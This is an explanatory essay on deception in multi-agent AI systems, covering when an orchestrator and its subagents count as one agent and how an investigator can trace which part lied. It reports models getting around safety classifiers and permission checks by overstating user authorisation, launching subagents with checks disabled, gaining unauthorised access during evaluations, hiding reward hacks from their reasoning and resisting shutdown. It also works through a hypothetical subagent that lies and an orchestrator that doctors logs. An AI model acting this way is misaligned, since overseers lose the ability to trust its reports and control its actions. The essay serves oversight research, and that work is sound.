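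Srinivasan and colleagues did not measure deception, and their results can be explained without it. They point out that an agent that stays within its assigned task may be sensibly following instructions. In the basic version of the team, the coders also could not message the manager or each other, so a coder's silence is weak evidence that it was hiding anything.

The remedies also suggest a gap in responsibility rather than a plan to deceive. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of the single agent. For the release example, this suggests that an orchestrator should ask for test results and also have a subagent decide whether the whole program is safe to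 release.

### Orchestrators that give false context

There is less documentation of the remaining case, in which an orchestrator gives a subagent false information or misleads a person through a subagent that does not know the truth. System cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks, describe some related behaviour but no clear example of it.

The closest evidence is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Anthropic monitored the model's use within the company and found it working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model also started subagents with their permission checks disabled. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card, gives the rates as under 0.01% for misrepresenting authorisation or otherwise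 working around restrictions, and under 0.001% for attempts to start such subagents.

Overstating the user's authorisation is more like deception than disabling a subagent's permission checks, which gives the subagent more power but not a false belief. A classifier that lets an action through because of a false claim of permission is an unwitting tool, and the people who rely on it may be the ones deceived. Anthropic says that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. It could still have been deceptive, since an agent can intend to create a false belief in order to help.

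Confusion could also produce a false claim of permission. In *Claude mixes up*, the programmer Dwyer (2026) describes a session in which Claude told itself that some typos were intentional, deployed the work and then insisted that Dwyer had said they were. Claude had apparently mistaken its own message for the user's. An orchestrator with this fault could sincerely tell a subagent that the user had approved a release, and the delegation message alone would not show whether the claim was a mistake or a lie.

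The system card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knows to be false when a system prompt asks it to and it judges the harm to be low. A subagent that behaves this way states a falsehood knowingly, so it is not an unwitting tool. But the idea came from whoever wrote the prompt, and following instructions is enough to explain the behaviour.

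In the clearest incident involving false context, people supplied that context. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had mistakenly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because the evaluators believed this themselves, they had misinformed the models without deceiving them.

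Examples may be scarce partly because of where developers look. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception by Mythos 5.1, but the company acknowledges that its automated behavioural tests include relatively few scenarios with several agents or very long tasks. If an orchestrator falsifies a log, its subagent's transcript can still be honest, so a monitor that reads each transcript separately could easily miss the deception.

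## When should an orchestrator and its subagents be treated as one agent?

Reading transcripts one at a time can miss a deception. Treating the whole system as one agent and judging it by what it tells the person could avoid this, but it is often unclear how many agents a system contains. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The copies started out identical but had separate tasks and memories. One could count them and the original as one agent, as eighteen, or as part of a larger agent that includes the other companies' agents.

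### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently, which is the same test that Sahbane and colleagues use. A firm that sets a price to make a profit is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become thriftier. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

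Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of reaching the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of slipping to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and going left gets it 30 per cent of the time. The mouse will start going left if it learns from repeated trials that the cheese is now usually on the left. It will do the same if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.

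Kenton and colleagues call the rule that governs each variable its mechanism. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. Their procedure finds agents by changing mechanisms:

1. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and see whether a given policy responds. The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the placing of the cheese.
2. Cut off the effects of the variable whose mechanism changed. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to the ice, so position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects to cut off, so the mouse wants it for its own sake.
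3. Cut off the effects of the decision. If the mouse's choice no longer moves it, it stops responding to the cheese, so its response was aimed at the consequences.
4. When a response passes both tests, label the variable that responds a decision and the variable it responds to a utility. Decisions and utilities that are linked in this way, directly or through one another, belong to one agent.

The proof that the procedure recovers the correct graph assumes that every agent learns of the changes and chooses its best response to them, that the experimenter can alter every mechanism, and that no two agents share a utility.

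The lying subagent gains when a program is deployed, and the honest orchestrator gains when the person decides correctly. If the developer starts rewarding the subagent for programs that the person holds back, it will report every program as faulty. If the developer changes what the orchestrator gains, the orchestrator's answers may change, but the subagent's reports will not, as long as the orchestrator's policy is held fixed. Under the procedure, they therefore count as two separate agents.

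### The actor and the critic

Some systems can be accurately described as either one agent or two. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's objective is accurate prediction, while the actor's is a high predicted reward. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies two agents in this design. The critic responds when the actions' effects on the world change, but the actor responds only if the critic's predictions change too.

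Neither of them is trying to get the reward, yet the system as a whole pursues it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a graph with only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues offer a coarser graph that leaves out the critic and has a single agent acting to get the reward.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, prove that this coarser graph is accurate. Their standard is that every change one can make in the coarse model must correspond to a change in the detailed one, and that both must then predict the same behaviour. Suppose action *a* leads to a good state with probability *s*, and the reward follows with probability *r*₁ in the good state and *r*₀ in the bad one. An accurate critic predicts a reward of

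*s r*₁ + (1 − *s*) *r*₀

for that action. An agent that wanted the reward would work out the same figure for each action and make the same choice as the actor, whatever the probabilities were.

An orchestrator that relies on an honest tester's reports is much like the actor relying on the critic. If the tester gains from reporting truthfully and the orchestrator gains from deciding correctly, together they behave like one agent that wants correct decisions. Describing them as one agent would fail if someone tampered with the tester, just as the coarse actor-critic graph cannot represent tampering with the critic.

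### Agents that want the same thing

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should draw the boundaries of AI agents according to their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. If each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will accept the punishment while Betty carries on. The law then has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

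That is a good rule for deterrence, but a shared goal is weak evidence that two parties have one mind. A government may lie to its own ambassador so that he will repeat the lie convincingly abroad. Although they want the same thing, he has been deceived on the traditional definition. Under the causal-game definition, the answer depends on whether he would have spoken differently had he known the truth.

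Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure goes wrong when agents share a utility. Their example is an assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences but can learn them only by watching what the human does. Because the robot's and the human's decisions respond to the same utility, the procedure assigns both decisions to one agent. The same problem arises with the honest orchestrator, since it and the person both gain when the person decides correctly. If the graph has a single variable for a correct decision, the procedure merges the orchestrator with the person and treats the lying subagent as a separate agent.

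They suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might fix this. An agent has sufficient recall if it can settle its policies in some order, with no circular dependence between them. In the assistance game, the robot's best way of reading the human and the human's best way of signalling depend on each other, which is a sign that there are two agents. The orchestrator and the person are in a similar circle, because what "sound" should lead the person to do depends on when the orchestrator says it. But the condition might also count a single agent that forgets what it has seen as two agents, so it would need some way to tell these cases apart.

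Jørgensen and colleagues give another reason not to merge agents with the same utility. Suppose an orchestrator and a tester can each use an old log format or a new one. Each gains 2 if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and nothing if their formats differ. They can get stuck with the old format because neither gains by switching alone. A merged agent would choose the new format for both, so it is not an accurate model of the pair.

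Describing two agents as one is accurate if each assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, or if both use what the economist Michael Bacharach called team reasoning, asking what would be best for the group to do. *Team agency and conditional games* objects that Bacharach's theory covers only behaviour that comes from deliberation, while the behaviour of people and other strategic agents has other causes too. The same objection applies to AI agents that coordinate because training has given them matching habits.

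### A model and its training

Adaptation can happen before a system is in use. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. A frozen policy no longer adapts, but training in a different environment would have produced a different one.

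A subagent that runs on a language model may count as an agent on its own or only together with its training. Its weights are usually frozen, but it may still adapt to changes it reads about, for example when it learns that someone has swapped the boxes on a form. If it instead reports "sound" out of a habit that training rewarded, and would do so even if told the report could no longer affect deployment, it counts as an agent only together with its training. The developer may have chosen the reward without foreseeing the habit, so this does not make the developer a deceiver.

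The number of agents can also depend on whether we consider how the system was trained. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes two instances of a model that solve different parts of a maths problem and receive a reward only if the combined answer is right. One training process adjusts both towards a single goal. The post also describes the reverse case, in which one model plays a red, a blue and a green player, and training rewards each colour's moves separately. The model then has no direct incentive to help green win when it plays red. A developer who wants to know whether an orchestrator and its subagents share a goal could therefore start by checking how they were rewarded in training.

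### The liar and its dupe as one agent

Suppose an analyst merges the lying subagent with its honest orchestrator and adds their payoffs together. As before, the subagent gains 2 from deployment and 1 from accuracy, the orchestrator gains *w* from a right decision, and the final answer repeats the report. The merged agent can expect:

- from always saying "sound", 2.9 + 0.9*w*
- from always telling the truth, 2.8 + *w*

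Lying is better only if *w* is below 1. In that case the merged agent deceives the person, because it would tell the truth if deployment were guaranteed. If *w* is above 1, the merged model predicts honesty. But *w* is not part of the real subagent's payoff, so the subagent lies whatever *w* is, and the person still receives false reports.

A merged agent might also be free to give a final answer that differs from its internal report. It could then report accurately, earn the 1 for accuracy and lie only in the final answer. This yields 3 + 0.9*w*, which is better than honesty if *w* is below 2.

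| *w* | What the real system does | Merged agent whose answer repeats its report | Merged agent whose answer can differ |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.5 | The subagent lies and the orchestrator believes it | Lies (3.35, against 3.30 for honesty) | Accurate report, false answer (3.45) |
| 1.5 | The same | Honest (4.30, against 4.25 for lying) | Accurate report, false answer (4.35) |
| 3 | The same | Honest (5.80, against 5.60 for lying) | Honest (5.80, against 5.70 for a false answer) |

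If the answer can differ from the report, the merged model can also lead an investigator to blame the wrong agent. When *w* is 1.5, the model predicts a true test report followed by a false answer, so an investigator who relied on it would wrongly suspect the orchestrator.

A deeper problem with adding the payoffs is that the prediction depends on *w*, the weight on the orchestrator's payoff, and neither agent's behavior can show what that weight should be. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by the same positive number never changes its choices, so the orchestrator behaves the same way whether *w* is 0.5 or 3. The sum has a definite meaning if a developer trains both agents on a joint reward, because the developer then sets the weights.

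A one-agent model can describe this system accurately if it treats the orchestrator as a channel and gives the single agent only the subagent's payoff. As long as the orchestrator keeps relaying reports, this model correctly predicts a false answer about every faulty program, whatever the value of *w*. The system behaves as though it wanted the program deployed, but only because the subagent has fooled the orchestrator.

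Both one-agent models leave out the deception within the system, because a merged agent has no one inside it to deceive. An analyst can also miss the deception by leaving out a variable. Kenton and colleagues warn that if a graph omits a decision, their procedure will label the variables it directly affects as decisions instead. If the graph omitted the subagent's report, the final answer would look like a decision aimed at the subagent's payoff, and a reader could easily mistake the orchestrator for the liar.

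### Moving the boundary

An analyst can treat the line between an agent and its environment as a choice. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents a decision as a table. Each row is something the agent can do, each column is a possible state of its environment, and each entry is the outcome of that action in that state. The same situation can have many such tables, or frames, depending on what the analyst counts as part of the agent.

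Let *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*) be the outcome when the subagent follows reporting policy *x*, the orchestrator follows answering policy *y* and the rest of the world is in state *z*. Two of the possible frames are:

- the subagent alone, with rows *x* and columns (*y*, *z*)
- the merged system, with rows (*x*, *y*) and columns *z*

The outcomes are the same in both frames. Garrabrant and colleagues call the relation between the frames multiplicative because the whole's options are combinations of its parts' options. One such combination is an accurate report followed by a false answer, which neither part could choose alone.

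They contrast this multiplicative relation with an additive one, which holds between an agent before and after a commitment. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, an online post on the same theory, compares the multiplicative relation to the one between a football player and the team, and illustrates the additive relation with someone who commits to carrying an umbrella. An orchestrator that commits to always using the careful tester has given up some options, but its environment is the same and it has not merged with the tester.

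The post also proves that every relation between a part and a whole can be broken down into a commitment followed by membership of a team. For example, a group of children might first choose football over baseball, and Alice then becomes one player on the football team. Similarly, an orchestrator often settles on a plan, and each subagent then fills a role in it.

Frames make it easier to see who controls the outcome. If an orchestrator relays every report from its subagent, the subagent's policy determines what the person reads, even though the orchestrator chooses the subagent's task and tools and writes the final answer. Control over a subagent is therefore a poor reason for treating the two as one agent, because the subagent can use the orchestrator's trust to control the answer.

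The theory has no rule for choosing a frame. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities and utilities for later work, so a frame cannot show what anyone believed or intended. A frame could group the subagent with the person as easily as with the orchestrator. Using a merged frame also means assuming that the combined agent can freely choose any row, although its parts may be unable to coordinate on it. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit considers the mathematics better suited to representing actions than beliefs or goals.

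### When a group acts as one

Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a group is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues summarise work by John Searle, Raimo Tuomela and Michael Bratman that bases group agency on shared intentions and joint commitments. On that view, an orchestrator and a subagent it tricks do not act as a group in deceiving a person, because the subagent does not know about the plan. Two agents that both know of a fault and agree to hide it might be acting as a group.

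Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process them, even if its members do not share beliefs or desires. An orchestrator that gathers its subagents' findings and acts on them may give a system this capacity. But if a reviewer notices a fault and never reports it, the system has not processed that finding. Similarly, in *Armstrong v Strain*, nobody combined what the owner knew with what his estate agent knew.

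Kulveit uses a behavioural test, asking whether it makes sense to model the collective as an agent. He is interested in cases where it is useful to model both the whole and its parts as agents at the same time. He thinks a theory of such cases should be able to describe conflicts between the levels. The lying subagent is one such conflict, and a model with only one level cannot represent it.

Jørgensen and colleagues also take a behavioural approach, and show that group agency can be a matter of degree. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They then changed the citizens' preferences. To predict the result, they trained a model that treated each country as a single agent, and compared its errors with those from assuming that pollution stayed the same.

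| How each country decided | Change in error from treating it as one agent |
| :- | :- |
| Payments gave citizens a reason to state their preferences truthfully | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote won | 88.6% lower |
| One citizen, picked at random, decided | 9.3% higher |

Citizens with different preferences can therefore behave much like one agent if their country has a stable way of combining those preferences. By analogy, an orchestrator that weighs all its subagents' findings may be easier to model as one agent than one that acts on whichever report arrives first. But the experiment tested only predictions of how much each country polluted. Someone could use a model to predict a system's final answers just as well and still not know whether the system's parts had deceived each other.

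The same paper proves that, under certain conditions, if none of the parts behind a decision ever adapts its policy, merging them does not produce an agent in any interesting sense. "Interesting" excludes the trivial case of constant utility, in which anything counts as an agent. Under those conditions, describing a chain of fixed scripts as one system does not make it a deceiver, even if it issues a false report.

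The parts of a system can also have goals even if the system as a whole doesn't. A comment on Kulveit's post gives the example of two players who can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. If one wants the results to match and the other wants them to differ, each may have a good reason to toss. But no goal for the pair would make two tosses the single best choice, because the pair could do at least as well by choosing the result that best serves that goal.

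### Copies of the same model

People who say "Claude lied" are usually treating every copy of a model as one speaker. *The Pando Problem* points out that talk of an AI scheming implies that some individual is doing it. We know who that individual is when a human schemes, but with an AI system it could be the model, one conversation or something else.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates. The model, meaning its architecture and weights, behaves very differently across conversations, so it is hard to attribute one coherent set of beliefs and desires to it. The hardware is no better, since several data centres may process one conversation and a single chip may process many. Beckmann and Butlin find the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, more promising. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues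 even if a different model takes over. Jonathan Birch rejects all of these, arguing that too little connects one step of processing to the next for any lasting individual to exist.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that a language model carries over more than the transcript. For each new word fragment, it draws on internal results computed at every earlier position. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the 101st fragment has 64,000 connections to these earlier results. This supports treating one conversation as a unit. It is also a reason to treat an orchestrator and its subagents as separate agents, because a subagent normally sends back only a final message. The orchestrator receives none of the internal results behind that message, even if both run on the same model.

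Whether two tasks share internal results can matter for deception. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* considers a model that writes some code and is then asked, in the same conversation, to check it for security flaws. If the model's internal results from writing the code contain a signal to start misbehaving, it can still use that signal during the check. If the system prompt at the start of the conversation is replaced before the check, the model has to process the whole conversation again, and the two tasks no longer share those results. A Claude Code fork begins with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, so it is closer to the orchestrator than an ordinary subagent is. After the split, the fork can receive information that the orchestrator does not.

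Models also adopt personas that can persist across conversations. Training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can make it act like a broadly malicious character in unrelated settings. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates for the individual that include the persona, one tied to a single instance and one to the model as a whole. If the individual is the persona of the whole model, an orchestrator and a subagent with the same persona could be one mind. But one instance could have seen a failed test that another had not, so an investigator would still have to check each instance separately to find out who knew about the fault.

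A shared model is a better reason to suspect collusion. According to the same post, models with a common training history may have similar misaligned goals and find it easier to agree on hidden signals. Arbel and colleagues cite some evidence that models care about their copies. Palisade Research found that several models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the machine held their only copy. But the message also said that they would never run again, which alone may have changed their behaviour.

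### Merging and imputation

Beckmann and Butlin report a recent proposal to count language models differently in different contexts, and they doubt that any one answer will prove clearly correct. For questions about deception, the most useful unit also depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | Most useful unit |
| :- | :- |
| Did the system give the person a false answer? | The whole system |
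| Who knew of the fault, and who wanted the program released? | Each instance, with what it saw and what it stood to gain |
| Which roles will retraining affect? | Every role that runs on the retrained model |
| Which person or company should answer for it? | Whoever the agents were acting for |

Answering the last question does not require treating the orchestrator and its subagents as one agent. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identity is close to imputation. A company can be responsible for what all its agents do without anyone deciding how many agents there are or whether they shared a goal.

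Innocent agency also supports only imputing one agent's act to another, not treating the two as a single agent. The doctrine treats the boy who gave the baby the fatal dose as an innocent agent, so it must treat him and Michael as separate agents.

Arbel and colleagues propose creating suitable units by law. Humans would own each "algorithmic corporation", but AI agents would run it, and it could hold property and be sued in its own name. The agents in charge would depend on its money and computing power, so they would have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. Over time, badly run corporations would lose their resources to better ones. If this worked, each corporation would behave more like a single agent. Arbel and colleagues accept that its managers would sometimes give power to the wrong agents and that its lower-level agents might have other goals. A tester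 inside such a corporation could therefore still lie to its orchestrator. The corporation might have to compensate the customer, but its managers would need to treat the tester as a separate agent to find out that it had deceived them.

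## How can an investigator find out which part of a system deceived?

Suppose a customer deployed the faulty program because the system reported it was sound. An investigator has the agents' transcripts and can run the system again from a saved copy. The transcripts show what each agent had seen when it acted. To find out an agent's goal, the investigator usually has to change something and see whether the agent behaves differently.

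### Checking whether the knowledge reached the speaker

The quickest check is to list everything the speaker had in its context when it made the false statement, including the delegation message and any files or test results it had opened. Anything it opened later doesn't count, because an orchestrator that opened the log an hour after vouching for the program did not know about the fault when it vouched.

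If the speaker's context contains no sign of the fault, the speaker did not lie about it, although it may have avoided looking. The investigator then needs to find an agent that had the information and work out why the information didn't reach the speaker. If the context does contain the fault, the speaker may still have missed it, since one failed test is easy to overlook in thousands of lines of output. The investigator can move the failure to the top of the log and run the speaker again. If the speaker now reports "faulty", it probably overlooked the failure the first time. If it still reports "sound", oversight is a poor explanation.

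An investigator can also compare the log that the subagent read with the original test output. If they differ, the orchestrator's transcript may contain the command that deleted the failures.

### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If an orchestrator wrote that the customer would not deploy the program after seeing the failures, and then deleted them, that would be strong evidence of a motive. The lack of such a statement would be much weaker evidence that the orchestrator had no motive.

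Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training process put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a model reward without doing the task properly) that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

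The difference matters to an investigator. Suppose it seems equally likely that a subagent ran its tests and that it skipped them, and its reasoning says nothing about skipping. If the model leaves out 11.2% of its shortcuts, the chance that it skipped the tests falls from 50% to about 10%. If it leaves out 36.4%, the chance falls only to about 27%. (Both figures assume that a subagent which ran the tests never writes that it skipped them.)

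Those rates come from a single run, and another model's rates could be very different. An unmentioned shortcut is not necessarily a deception, since a model can leave a shortcut out of its reasoning and still admit it in its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already raised the general problem that a model's written reasoning can be incomplete. Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

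### Changing one thing and running the system again

An investigator who can rerun the system does not have to rely on what the agents wrote. Four changes are useful in the release example:

- Show the subagent the genuine log and point out the failures.
- Tell both agents that the customer will deploy the program whatever the report says.
- Replace the subagent with an honest one that receives the same materials.
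- Replace the orchestrator with an honest one that knows whatever the original knew.

The table gives the results expected if each agent gains a little from accuracy and any agent that misleads does so only to get the program deployed. In the third row, the orchestrator left the log out of its delegation message to keep the message short.

| What happened | Subagent sees the failures | Deployment is certain | Honest subagent | Honest orchestrator |
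| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The orchestrator doctored the log | It reports the fault | The orchestrator stops doctoring | Falsehood remains | Falsehood disappears |
| The subagent lied | It still reports "sound" | The subagent reports the fault | Falsehood disappears | Falsehood remains |
| Knowledge was innocently divided | It reports the fault | Nothing changes | Falsehood remains | Falsehood remains |
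| Both knew and both misled | It still reports "sound" | Both become accurate | Falsehood remains | Falsehood disappears |

Showing the subagent the truth tests its belief. If it then reports the fault, it had been relying on the log and was not lying about the program. This does not show that the subagent is an agent, because a program that copies the log's result would do the same. If the subagent still reports "sound", ignorance does not explain the report. But the subagent may be following an instruction or filling in a template, so the investigator still has to test what its goal was.

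The investigator can test the orchestrator's intention by guaranteeing that the program will be deployed. If the orchestrator then stops doctoring the log, it was doing so to get the program deployed. If it continues, it has another reason, which may be innocent, such as saving space. It may also want a clean report for its own sake, perhaps because training rewarded it for clean reports. The investigator can check this by guaranteeing a clean report from the subagent instead of guaranteeing deployment. If the doctoring stops only then, the orchestrator was trying to deceive the subagent, and the customer's mistake was a side effect.

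Replacing a part shows whether the falsehood depended on it, not whether that part deceived anyone. When both agents misled, the falsehood remains after the subagent is replaced with an honest one, because the orchestrator would have lied anyway. An investigator who tried only the two replacements would get the same results as for a doctored log and would wrongly clear the subagent. The test can also lead an investigator to blame an honest part. If an orchestrator sends faulty programs to an honest but careless tester, a careful replacement will find the fault and the falsehood will disappear.

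Replacing one agent can also change how the other behaves. If an investigator replaces an orchestrator that questions only bad news with one that checks every report, the subagent may stop lying, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the first orchestrator told the lie. When both agents run on the same model, changing the subagent's instructions before changing its model helps show whether the lie depends on the instructions or the model.

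One rerun is rarely enough, because a language model's output is partly random. An orchestrator that doctors one log in ten has about a 35% chance of doctoring none in ten reruns. Some models also detect that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result.

### The behavioural test of intention

The test that guarantees deployment comes from *The Reasons that Agents Act*, in which Ward and colleagues set out in 2024 a way to infer intention without knowing an agent's payoffs. Let Γ(*M*) be the policy that an agent adopts in situation *M*. Let *M*′ be the same situation, except that certain outcomes are fixed at the values the agent's policy would have given them. The agent behaviourally intends those outcomes if

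Γ(*M*′) ≠ Γ(*M*),

and if fixing only some of them, or fixing them in fewer settings, would not have changed its policy.

This test agrees with their definition of subjective intention if the agent always chooses the best policy and, in a tie, prefers the alternative to the original.

The orchestrator that doctors logs shows why. Guaranteeing deployment raises the value of sending the true log from 2.8 to 3. The value of always sending a clean log stays at 2.9, because the clean log already secured deployment every time, so the true log becomes the better choice. More generally, if an agent that always chooses the best policy switches when an outcome is guaranteed, the alternative must have become at least as good as the original, which is what subjective intention requires. Conversely, if the agent subjectively intends the outcome, guaranteeing it makes the alternative at least as good,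 so the agent switches.

Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They asked it about aspirin for a heart attack and, in another trial, instructed it to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that it was a good choice. When the question mentioned an apple, GPT-4 still hinted at a banana. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

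In another version, GPT-4 learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, then, once the user had said "monkey", at "banana". The test therefore also detects the steps an agent takes towards its goal, and an orchestrator's intent to get a false report would show up as one of these steps.

An investigator can use a control like the question about the apple. As well as telling the orchestrator that deployment is certain, the investigator can separately tell it, in similar words, that something irrelevant is certain, such as the publication of the user manual. If the orchestrator stops doctoring the log after the irrelevant message too, deployment was probably not what mattered.

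### When the naive test gives the wrong answer

The C-4 case shows why such controls are necessary. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive, but did not translate them when the user claimed to already know how to make it. The naive test therefore implies that GPT-4 meant to teach the user.

Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, C-4. Teaching the user would then have been unintentional, just as Louis did not intend to run over his uncle when he hit a pedestrian he hadn't recognised. Or GPT-4 may have understood the instructions from the start, but put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness only once the user mentioned C-4. In that case, it may have intended to teach the user.

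A third prompt could help to separate these effects by naming C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, it would be reacting to the name rather than the guarantee. The release example has the same problem. Telling an orchestrator that the customer will deploy the program "despite the fault" also tells it that there is a fault. If it then stops sending clean logs, it may be doing so only because it has learned of the fault.

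In practice, nobody can test every combination of outcomes that might have been an agent's reason. The investigator also has to understand the situation as the agent does, and the translation case shows how easily their understandings can differ. DECEPEVAL's comparison of neutral and induced tasks avoids part of this difficulty, because the agent learns nothing new about the facts of the task. But the comparison does not show which outcome the agent is pursuing.

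### Finding the step that caused a failure

A long run may contain hundreds of steps, and an investigator can't test them all, so researchers have been automating the search for the step where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated all the systems except Magentic-One, which was built by hand and has an orchestrator and agents that browse the web and read files.

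Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let *τ* be the original run and *τ*′ the run after someone corrects an agent's mistake at one step. The mistake is a decisive error if

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the benchmark treats the earliest as the cause of the failure. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels before they discussed them.

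Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the errors. A model that read the whole log at once named the right agent 53.5% of the time on average. A model that read one step at a time named the right agent less often but found the exact step more often, 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, every method almost always failed to find the step. The methods were more useful in aggregate, since each correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across all the failures of the hand-built system.

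Later methods try to follow an error through the run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called EMFA. It starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and works backwards to find which earlier steps supplied the information used there. It then works forwards, labelling each step by whether it introduced, passed on, altered or corrected an error. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Finally, a language model considers up to four candidate errors and judges which one's correction would have rescued the task. *FALAT* (2026) also searches along the dependencies between steps.

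| Method | Right agent, hand-built | Right step, hand-built | Right agent, generated | Right step, generated |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| One step at a time (2025) | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| Dependency-guided search (June 2026) | 73.0% | 29.1% | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Error-propagation modelling (October 2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

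The 2025 figures in the table are for models that did not know the correct answer to the task. The dependency-guided figures come from the best configuration that *FALAT* reports, and Liao and colleagues list lower figures for it on the generated systems. Another method, in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), filters out irrelevant detail but keeps the record of which step called which. Combined with an existing method, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases overall and the right step in 50.0%.

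These are large improvements in little more than a year, but even the best methods miss the exact step at least half the time. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, and none of the three newer open-weight models they tested did better. They did not test the strongest models of 2026, which might do better.

### Why the cause of a failure need not be a deceiver

EMFA's distinction between introducing an error and passing it on fits the release example well. If the orchestrator doctored the log, its edit introduced the error and the honest subagent's summary passed it on. But a subagent that misreads a genuine log introduces an error at the same step as one that lies about it. Both subagents receive the same label because correcting the report would make the run succeed in either case, and the definition of a decisive error does not include what an agent believed or wanted.

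An investigator who blames the earliest error may also miss the liar. Suppose the subagent lied, but would have been honest if the orchestrator had asked for the test output as evidence. An annotator who counts the missing request as an error will blame the orchestrator, because its delegation message came first, even though it deceived nobody. That finding may still be useful for improving the system.

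When both agents misled the customer, each version blames only one of them, depending on how it treats the steps after a correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps are adjusted to be correct as well. Correcting the subagent's report would then rescue the run, so their version blames the subagent. Liao and colleagues let the rest of the run unfold after the correction. The orchestrator would still tell the customer that the program was sound, so only its final answer is a decisive error, and their version blames the orchestrator.

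An investigator may need to identify the step as well as the agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can name the right agent but the wrong step, because the same agent may act many times. For example, an orchestrator words the task, prepares the log and writes the final answer. A mistake in wording the task suggests careless delegation, while deleting failures from the log may be deception. Failure attribution methods also start from a failed run, so they would not flag a subagent whose lie the orchestrator caught in time.

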